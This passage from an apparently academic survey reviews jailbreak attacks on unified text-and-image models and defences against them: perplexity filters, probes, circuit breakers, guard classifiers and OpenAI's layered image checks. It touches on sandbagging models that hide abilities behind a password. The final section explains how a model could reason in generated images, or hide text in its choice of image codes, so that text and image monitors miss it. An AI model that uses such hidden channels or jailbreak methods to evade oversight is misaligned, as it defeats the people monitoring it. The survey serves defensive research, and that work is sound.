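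These success rates also count unsafe answers that have drifted from the request. When Guo, Du and colleagues required an answer to be both unsafe and relevant, NarrativeAttack's rate on AdvBench fell from 94.6% to 72.6% for Janus-Pro and from 88.3% to 42.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their relevance judge may be too strict, though, because it accepted barely a third of the unsafe answers that Janus-Pro and BAGEL gave to unmodified requests, where drift should be rare. Wang and Huang report no relevance check, although their method rewords the question and may lose some of its meaning.

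Screening only the generated pictures or only the scene descriptions did little to stop NarrativeAttack. Its success rate against Janus-Pro on AdvBench was still 94.4% with the pictures screened and 88.4% with the descriptions screened. Screening the whole conversation cut the rate to 2.3%, but mainly because the attack's last message contained a harmful example. When a harmless example replaced it, the attack succeeded 70.0% of the time without screening and 66.4% of the time with the whole conversation screened.

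### Planning in words before drawing

In the other direction, the understanding side of the model prepares a prompt for the drawing side. Wang and Huang took 2,215 prompts about sexual content from the public collections I2P and T2I-RiskyPrompt. They compared drawing directly with drawing after an ordinary planning step, which used the template from BAGEL's developers. They expected planning to make the model more cautious, and in most cases it did.

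Each cell in the table shows the percentage of images that one of three automatic detectors flagged, first without planning and then with it. The detectors give widely different results for the same images, so the change within a cell is more informative than either percentage alone.

| Model and prompts | Q16 | NudeNet | Multimodal judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro, I2P | 18.4 → 13.5 | 6.6 → 5.4 | 70.9 → 64.2 |
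| Janus-Pro, borderline | 28.0 → 22.0 | 44.0 → 30.7 | 94.1 → 81.4 |
| Janus-Pro, explicit | 33.0 → 24.5 | 70.7 → 47.8 | 97.4 → 81.0 |
| BAGEL, I2P | 18.5 → 20.2 | 12.8 → 13.0 | 66.7 → 67.4 |
| BAGEL, borderline | 15.4 → 9.4 | 48.6 → 47.3 | 93.3 → 88.1 |
| BAGEL, explicit | 23.8 → 18.7 | 77.0 → 78.9 | 95.3 → 88.7 |

Planning lowered all nine figures for Janus-Pro, by as much as 23 points. For BAGEL, it lowered five and raised four, including all three for I2P, though each increase was under two points. Wang and Huang therefore overstate the result when they say that planning consistently reduces unsafe output.

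Wang and Huang found that the plans they read tended to describe the scene in more neutral terms. Unlike a refusal, this still produces an image. The written plan becomes part of the context and can affect every image code that follows, so caution that a model learned from text can influence a picture if the model has to describe it in words first. But most of the images from borderline and explicit prompts still failed the multimodal judge, so planning is a weak safeguard by itself.

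The same step can also produce more unsafe images when an attacker writes its instructions. When Wang and Huang told the models to make the prompt more visually explicit, NudeNet's detection rate on I2P rose from 12.8% to 42.3% for BAGEL and from 6.6% to 25.4% for Janus-Pro. On the borderline and explicit prompts, which already produced many unsafe images, the changes were smaller and four of the twelve figures fell.

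This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the coupling either. SneakyPrompt, an existing attack on image generators, reached 38.2% and 21.2% on the same two measures, about four points below Wang and Huang's method. Most of the increase evidently came from changing the prompt, regardless of who or what changed it.

### Requests for text and a picture together

In *UnifiedAttack*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) study requests for harmful text and a matching picture in one response. Their benchmark has 495 requests, 403 from MM-SafetyBench and 92 new ones about disinformation, such as requests for forged evidence to support a false story. A language model chose the MM-SafetyBench requests by judging in advance whether a picture would make the answer more harmful.

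The attack surrounds a request with harmless-looking context and examples, and makes the model write a neutral plan before carrying out the task. GPT-4o-mini rated the combined output from 0 to 10, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success.

| Model | Plain request | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 24.2% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 32.5% | 88.9% |
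| BAGEL | 44.0% | 80.4% |

The attack did not help in every category. For sexual content, it lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 43.8% on GPT-4.1 and from 56.3% to 50.0% on BAGEL, though the benchmark has only 32 such requests.

Luo and colleagues use a written plan as part of their attack, whereas in Wang and Huang's experiment a written plan made most images safer. The two results are compatible because an ordinary planning template lets the model tone the scene down, while Luo and colleagues dictate the form of the plan and commit the model to following it. They argue that the model then complies to stay consistent with its plan. That's plausible, but they did not test the plan and the surrounding context separately, so either could be responsible for most of the effect.

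The attack is also weaker evidence about combining text and images than its design suggests. Luo and colleagues did not score the text and the picture each on its own, so they have not measured how much worse the combination is. In their method, the model writes the plan, the answer and the description of the picture as text, and a visual decoder then produces the image. The model could have refused in text at any point before the decoder began drawing, so its failure to refuse is a failure of text safety and does not test whether safety transfers to images.

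### When the generated codes stay in the stream

BAGEL and Janus-Pro don't keep their input and output images in one discrete vocabulary, so each has to turn an image it generates into pixels and read it back as continuous features. A model with a shared discrete stream can skip these steps because it can read the codes it generates directly. *How Long Can Unified Multimodal Models Generate Images Reliably?* (2026) describes this kind of generation as one growing sequence, in which each new image or piece of text depends on everything before it. *Thinking with Generated Images* uses Anole for this reason, and notes that many models described as unified produce only text or only images in a given response.

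The drawing could pass between the two steps as image codes, so an image filter could inspect it only if the surrounding software first decoded those codes into a picture.

The model would also read exactly the codes it wrote. In their tests, Jovanović and colleagues found that decoding an image to pixels and encoding it again changes many of its codes. They suggest that this happens partly because developers don't train tokenizers on decoded images. For the image generator Infinity, *BitMark* (2025) reports that only about 2.4% of tokens survived, although 77% of their bits did. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* finds that when a code changes, the new one tends to resemble the old one more than a random code would. Most of the visible content should therefore survive, though fine details might not. An attack that needs only a recognisable object would gain little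 from exact codes.

A shared sequence might help the model refuse. In Wang and Huang's method, the last step receives only the reworded question and the picture. In a single sequence, the model would also have the written description of the object, and could refuse because of it. An attacker could avoid this by saving the picture and uploading it in a new conversation, but the tokenizer would then encode it again. Keeping the history does not guarantee safety, however. NarrativeAttack did better on Janus-Pro over several turns (94.6%) than in one (85.0%).

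In Chameleon and Emu3, how well the drawing's harmful meaning reaches later text may depend on the marker that ends the image. This assumes that generated images work like the input images Serra and colleagues studied.

In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Emu3 by placing an image in the context before harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and judging only the final answer. The attack success rate was 72.4% with no earlier image, 79.2% after a neutral one and 83.9% after a harmful one. Five identical runs of another model in the study, Qwen3-VL-8B, varied by more than seven points, so the 6.8-point rise after a neutral image could be chance. The 11.5-point rise after a harmful image is less likely to be. Tian and colleagues do not say whether Emu3 drew these images itself. Emu3's drawing and question-answering versions are separate models, so the images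 may have come from elsewhere.

Models can also give safer answers after an earlier image. Tian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often when a model had first used an image tool on a harmless task, in all seven vision-language models for which they report this comparison. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the success rate fell from 36.1% to 23.8%, and it was 25.7% when a blank or noisy image replaced the tool's output. Emu3, which uses a shared token stream, doesn't support these tools, so the researchers could not repeat the test on that kind of model.

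Emu3 is poorly suited to testing these attacks because it already complies with harmful requests at a high rate without them, which leaves little refusal for an attack to remove. Chameleon has the opposite problem because it refuses nearly every question that comes with an image.

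## What filters, probes and classifiers can detect in a mixed stream

Developers can add a monitor to catch harm that a model fails to refuse. A monitor is any filter, probe or classifier that inspects a model's inputs, activations or outputs for harm. In a shared discrete stream it can sit in five places:

| Place | What a monitor can read there | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | The user's words | Harm that is only in an image, or that comes from combining harmless-looking inputs |
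| Input image codes | Exactly what the language model receives | Most of the meaning, unless the monitor has learned that tokenizer's codes |
| Activations | How the model represents words and pictures together | Harm that the model has not recognised |
| Output tokens | Text, and a picture that no one has seen yet | Details that the decoder adds afterwards |
| Decoded image | What the user would see, however the request was worded | What the user asked for, and whether a person in the picture is real |

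An input picture's codes can fail to match what the picture shows. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues altered a photo of a train so that UniTok-MLLM described a panda, an ordinary image filter would still have received a picture of a train. A developer could decode the input codes back into a picture and check that instead, but this check may also miss the attack. In Loughzali and colleagues' tests of MedITok, the tokenizer-only attack hardly affected diagnoses from decoded pictures, but it made diagnoses from the quantised vectors worse than guessing.

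A classifier that reads raw codes needs separate training for each tokenizer, because the same number stands for something different in another codebook. A list of forbidden code sequences would be easy to evade, since many different sequences decode to nearly the same picture. If a model generates an image row by row, software could decode the top half, check it for harmful content, and stop the model before it generates the rest.

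A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. The simplest kind computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from the activation vector $h$, with weights $w$ and an offset $b$ learned from labelled examples. Lee, Shu and Xiong found internal signals for harmful combinations of image and text that the model did not use when it refused. This weakens the signals as an explanation of refusal, but a monitor can use them even if the model does not. However, the models they studied were adapter-based. In Chameleon, image and text activations are almost at right angles, so a probe trained on text may detect little in images.

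### Perplexity filtering

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that a language model finds hard to predict. The strings that GCG produces usually look like gibberish, so they should stand out. For a sequence of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20.

Suppose a ten-token request has a perplexity of 20 and an attacker adds ten tokens with a probability of 1/2,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises to 200, so a filter with a threshold of 100 would block it. Now suppose the prompt also includes an image of 1,024 codes with a probability of 1/500 each. The image supplies nearly all the tokens, so the attacker's string raises the perplexity only from 485 to 491. A filter for a mixed stream therefore has to score the text and the image separately.

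A shared-stream model already predicts image codes, so it can measure an image's perplexity (how hard its tokens are to predict) without an extra network. Rando and colleagues measured how their attacks changed Chameleon-7B's perplexity per token. Adding text optimised for an individual request raised a prompt's perplexity by 2.51. Jailbreak images had lower perplexity than a set of 50 harmless images, by 1.14 with the one-hot shortcut and 1.21 with the embedding shortcut. A filter that blocks high-perplexity inputs would therefore be less likely to block these jailbreak images than harmless ones.

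The filter is also unreliable for text. The GCG string that worked on the most unseen requests raised perplexity by only 0.14, while a slightly less successful one raised it by 3.02.

A filter could also block inputs with unusually low perplexity, but it would probably block plain or repetitive pictures too. The published averages don't show how much the scores for harmless and jailbreak images overlap, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from them. The image figures also come from tests with the shortcut active, so perplexity could differ with the real tokenizer.

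An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can optimise for low perplexity as well as for compliance. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes these filters as effective only against attacks that don't adapt to them.

### Circuit breakers

The same paper introduced circuit breakers, a method that retrains a model so that once its activations start to represent harmful content, they can no longer be used to continue the output. The method doesn't need to recognise any particular attack.

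Training uses a frozen copy of the original model and two sets of examples, one harmful and one harmless. Let $r_0(x)$ be the original model's activations for an example $x$ and $r(x)$ those of the model in training. For a harmful example $x_s$ and a harmless one $x_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(r(x_s), r_0(x_s))\big) + c_r \lVert r(x_r) - r_0(x_r) \rVert_2$$

The first term pushes the activations for harmful content away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it. The second term keeps the activations for harmless content as they were. The coefficients $c_s$ and $c_r$ set the balance between the two terms, which shifts towards the second as training goes on.

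If the original activation for a harmful example was (3, 4), for instance, an activation of (4, −3) would make the first term zero. The new vector has the same length, but later layers never learned to continue from it, so the model may refuse or write nonsense.

Rando and colleagues trained circuit breakers for Chameleon-7B on text alone, then created new jailbreak images and GCG strings against the protected model. The table gives percentages of the 80 test requests. The last column is 100% minus the unsafe answers and refusals. It is the minimum share of responses that were neither, because the two judges sometimes counted one answer as both.

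| Attack | Unsafe, original model | Unsafe, circuit breakers | Refused, circuit breakers | Neither, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.3 | 81.3 | 17.4 |
| Image for each request, one-hot | 71.3 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 33.8 |
| Image for each request, embedding | 70.0 | 3.8 | 64.6 | 31.6 |
| Text for each request, GCG | 63.8 | 10.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| One image for all requests, embedding | 72.5 | 10.0 | 53.8 | 36.2 |
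| Refusal direction removed | 81.3 | 5.0 | 38.8 | 56.2 |

Circuit breakers trained on text worked at least as well against images as against text. This is the most encouraging result for the idea that safety learned from text covers the whole stream. But the harmful requests and answers were all in words, so the experiment doesn't show whether circuit breakers would react to a harmful picture or to harmful image codes the model is generating.

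Many of the answers in the last column were probably garbled, since Rando and colleagues write that circuit breakers often make models unusable. To exclude gibberish, they rejected answers with more than 15 special characters, but only from the protected model. This rule could also exclude a harmful answer that contains computer code. They don't report how well the protected model handles ordinary requests, so it is unclear how much the defence impairs normal use.

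The attacks were only partly adaptive. Rando and colleagues optimised them against the protected model, but still aimed at getting the model to begin its response agreeably, while circuit breakers act on the harmful content that follows. An attack designed to defeat circuit breakers would also try to keep the activations from changing direction.

Later work on language models suggests that circuit breakers resist fixed interventions much better than ones tailored to each input. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. One fixed change to the activations restored 99% of the ability in an ordinary locked model but none of it after circuit breaking. Similarly, in the last row of the table, removing a single refusal direction stopped working. However, the paper also notes, citing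 Schwinn and Geisler (2024), that attacks that optimise the embeddings separately for each input do break circuit breakers. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) found that circuit breakers helped a text-only Llama model against single attacks but not against a combination of attacks.

Embedding attacks need control over the vectors that enter the language model. Someone who can only upload pictures to a shared-stream model lacks that control, because the tokenizer replaces every vector with one of its codes. Quantisation might therefore make circuit breakers harder to defeat on a hosted model, although an attacker can still search among the codes. Earlier defences give reason for caution. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) used better attacks to break all thirteen defences it examined, even though their developers had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive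 attacks.

### Image classifiers that disagree

Guard models are separate networks that classify content as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4 reads text and images, and Google's ShieldGemma 2 classifies images. Both take ordinary pictures as input, not image codes.

How well any such classifier works depends on which images count as unsafe, and automatic judges differ widely on this. In Wang and Huang's tests of BAGEL with the I2P prompts, Q16 flagged 18.5% of the images and NudeNet flagged 12.8%, while a multimodal language model flagged 66.7%. At least 35% of the images were therefore flagged by the language model but not by Q16 or NudeNet.

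The detectors check for different things. Q16 is a general classifier of inappropriate images. NudeNet detects exposed body parts from a fixed list and flags an image if its confidence exceeds 0.5. The language model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, checks whether an image matches a description of harm. I2P has no such descriptions, so Wang and Huang had GPT-4o write one for each prompt. A mild picture could match its description without showing any of the exposed body parts on NudeNet's list.

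The choice of detector can change which model seems safer. On the explicit prompts, Q16 flagged more images from Janus-Pro than from BAGEL, while NudeNet flagged more from BAGEL. A developer who tests a filter with the same detector the filter uses for blocking would learn little about what gets through.

Classifiers are more reliable when they are given the user's request. Peng and colleagues compared their automatic judge with labels from three people on the results of 229 malicious image edits. The judge agreed with people on 93.0% of the edits when it had a summary of the user's intent. It agreed on 79.9% when it had only the finished image, and disagreements rose from 16 to 46. An edit can be small, and marks added to make someone look injured may mean little without the request. People may also have labelled the images less consistently without the request, in which case some of the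 46 disagreements are not the judge's errors.

For images generated from text, including the request made no real difference (92.3% with it and 92.8% without). The weakness is specific to editing, where the harm can come from what changed. A monitor that checks edits therefore needs the original image and the instruction as well as the result.

Across the seven tasks, the judge disagreed with people on 163 responses when it was given the user's intent and on 185 when it was not. Only 55 responses were in both groups, which is a good reason to run the judge both ways.

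Peng and colleagues also repeated the evaluation with a much larger judge from the same family. The share of responses marked unsafe, taking intent into account, rose from 23.3% to 31.2%, and for edited images from 36.0% to 42.3%. The largest published increase, from 31.4% to 42.0%, was for written answers to harmful questions about harmful images. For harmful text requests without an image, the shares from the two judges were nearly the same, at 21.7% and 22.2%.

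Peng and colleagues conclude from this that their original results are unlikely to overestimate safety, but the figures suggest the opposite. If the larger judge is right, the smaller one missed about a quarter of the unsafe responses. The larger judge may instead be raising many false alarms. They compared only the smaller judge with people, so their data can't show which judge is right.

### Safeguards around deployed image generators

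Companies that host an image generator can combine several monitors. *OpenAI's Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three layers of checks on the image generation that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025. The chat model can decline to start an image. If it goes ahead, text and image classifiers check the prompt. After generation, classifiers and a multimodal model trained on OpenAI's content policies check the image. OpenAI describes the generator as autoregressive and embedded in GPT-4o, but doesn't say whether it uses discrete image codes.

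OpenAI tested the two outer layers with and without the chat model's refusals:

| Test set | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, filters and refusals | Acceptable requests refused, filters only | Acceptable requests refused, filters and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks written by people | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Attacks generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
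| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the attacks written by people, refusals removed about a third of the unsafe output that the filters had missed, but more than doubled the share of acceptable requests that the system turned down. Refusals changed little on realistic prompts. These figures measure only what refusals add to the filters, so they don't show how much harm the chat model would prevent without the filters, but they suggest that OpenAI's protection against harmful images came mostly from the filters.

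The 2026 system cards describe the first layer differently. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (2026) lists safety classifiers that reject a request before it reaches the image model, and no longer lists the chat model's own refusals as a layer. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that GPT-5's refusals of image requests all came from the system, though they tested an earlier product.

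The card also reports how many policy-violating images each layer catches. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its policies, without blocking any. An automatic grader judged each image ten times and decided by consensus whether it broke a policy. In thinking mode, the system reasons and can use tools before it generates an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
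| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke a policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 images | 58 images |

In both modes, the image check caught more violations than the prompt check, but each caught some that the other missed. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 images that the image check had missed. Both checks missed 27 images, compared with about 20 expected if they had failed independently, so some violations are evidently hard to spot in either the prompt or the image.

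Thinking mode produced far fewer images that broke a policy, which OpenAI attributes to training the model to turn a harmful request into a safe one. Wang and Huang saw a similar effect when they made Janus-Pro plan in words before drawing. The violations that remained were harder to detect, perhaps because the model had already made the obvious cases safe. These two effects nearly cancelled out, and in both modes slightly under 0.9% of all generated images broke a policy and escaped both checks.

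That figure includes only violations the grader recognised. Given how much judges disagree about images, the true rate could be noticeably higher, especially if the grader and the monitor miss the same violations.

*OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a new check that examines uploaded images and prompts together, meant to catch malicious edits. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of check should help. Among prompts designed to produce violations, 1.09% led to an unsafe image that Images 2.5 would have shown the user, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant.

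The system relies on its blocking layers much more for sexual content than for hate. It blocked 89.1% of the sexual-content prompts and produced safe pictures for 10.4%, compared with 11.9% and 87.7% for the hate prompts. The card doesn't separate requests that the system rejected in advance from images that it drew and then withheld, so the sexual-content figure doesn't show what the image model would have drawn. Neither of the 2026 cards describes the image model's architecture.

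A monitor may need more than the finished picture to tell whether an image breaks a rule. In January 2026, according to *Privacy International's Collateral Damage*, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, could turn ordinary photos of real people into sexualised images. Musk wrote that month that Grok's adult setting should allow upper-body nudity for imaginary adults but not real ones. A realistic picture can look the same in either case, so to apply such a rule, a monitor also needs the uploaded photo and the user's request.

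These events are not evidence about shared discrete streams. *xAI's Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes Aurora, a model that predicts the next token in mixed text and image data, but does not state whether the image tokens are discrete. The lawsuits over the altered photos concern Grok Imagine, which xAI presents as a newer model.

xAI announced restrictions in January. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that the magazine Wired had found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website. Their presence there doesn't show whether users made them before or after the restrictions. Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok on November 23, as Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, reports. Both states allege that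 the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. X's safety team replied that people had deliberately got around the protections and that the company had strengthened them. The courts have not yet decided either case.

### Reasoning that never appears as text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes models that openly wrote that they would hack or sabotage a task. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch misbehaviour it would miss by looking only at actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this fails if the model reasons illegibly, in code, or without writing its reasoning down.

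A model with a shared discrete stream can do part of its reasoning in images. Models built on Anole already generate intermediate images while working on a task. A monitor that reads only text would find a long run of codes between a start-of-image token and an end marker, so it might miss how the image connects a harmless question to a harmful answer.

A model can also write its reasoning as words in an image. To test whether the Images 2.5 models had dangerous biological or cyber knowledge, OpenAI told them to generate an image containing a reasoning scratchpad and a final answer. OpenAI graded only the answers, and neither model reached the company's threshold for high capability. A text monitor would have read only the instruction, but an image monitor that can read text could have read the scratchpad.

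*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a monitor can miss when it sees only part of a model's output. The study gave text models misleading hints and checked whether they acknowledged a hint's influence in their reasoning, their answer or both. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and more than 90% for two of the models. These models reasoned entirely in text, so the percentages don't carry over to pictures, but a text monitor would miss drawn reasoning in much the same way.

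Software can decode every intermediate image and pass it to an image monitor together with the surrounding text. This takes extra computation, and the monitor has to interpret sketches the model drew for its own use, in which an arrow between two boxes might mean many things. The monitor should also keep the whole sequence, because the earlier attacks split a request between words and pictures so that each part looked harmless.

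Decoding an image to pixels may lose information that the model can use when it generates later tokens. The model reads the image's codes, and different codes can decode to almost the same patch. If a model could choose freely between two such codes at half of the 1,024 positions in a Chameleon image, the choices could carry 512 bits, or 64 characters of plain text, without visibly changing the picture. Watermarks for generated images also hide a signal in choices like these. Reasoning hidden this way is only a theoretical risk so far, but an image classifier could not detect it. A probe on the model's activations might detect it if the hidden content affected what the model wrote later.
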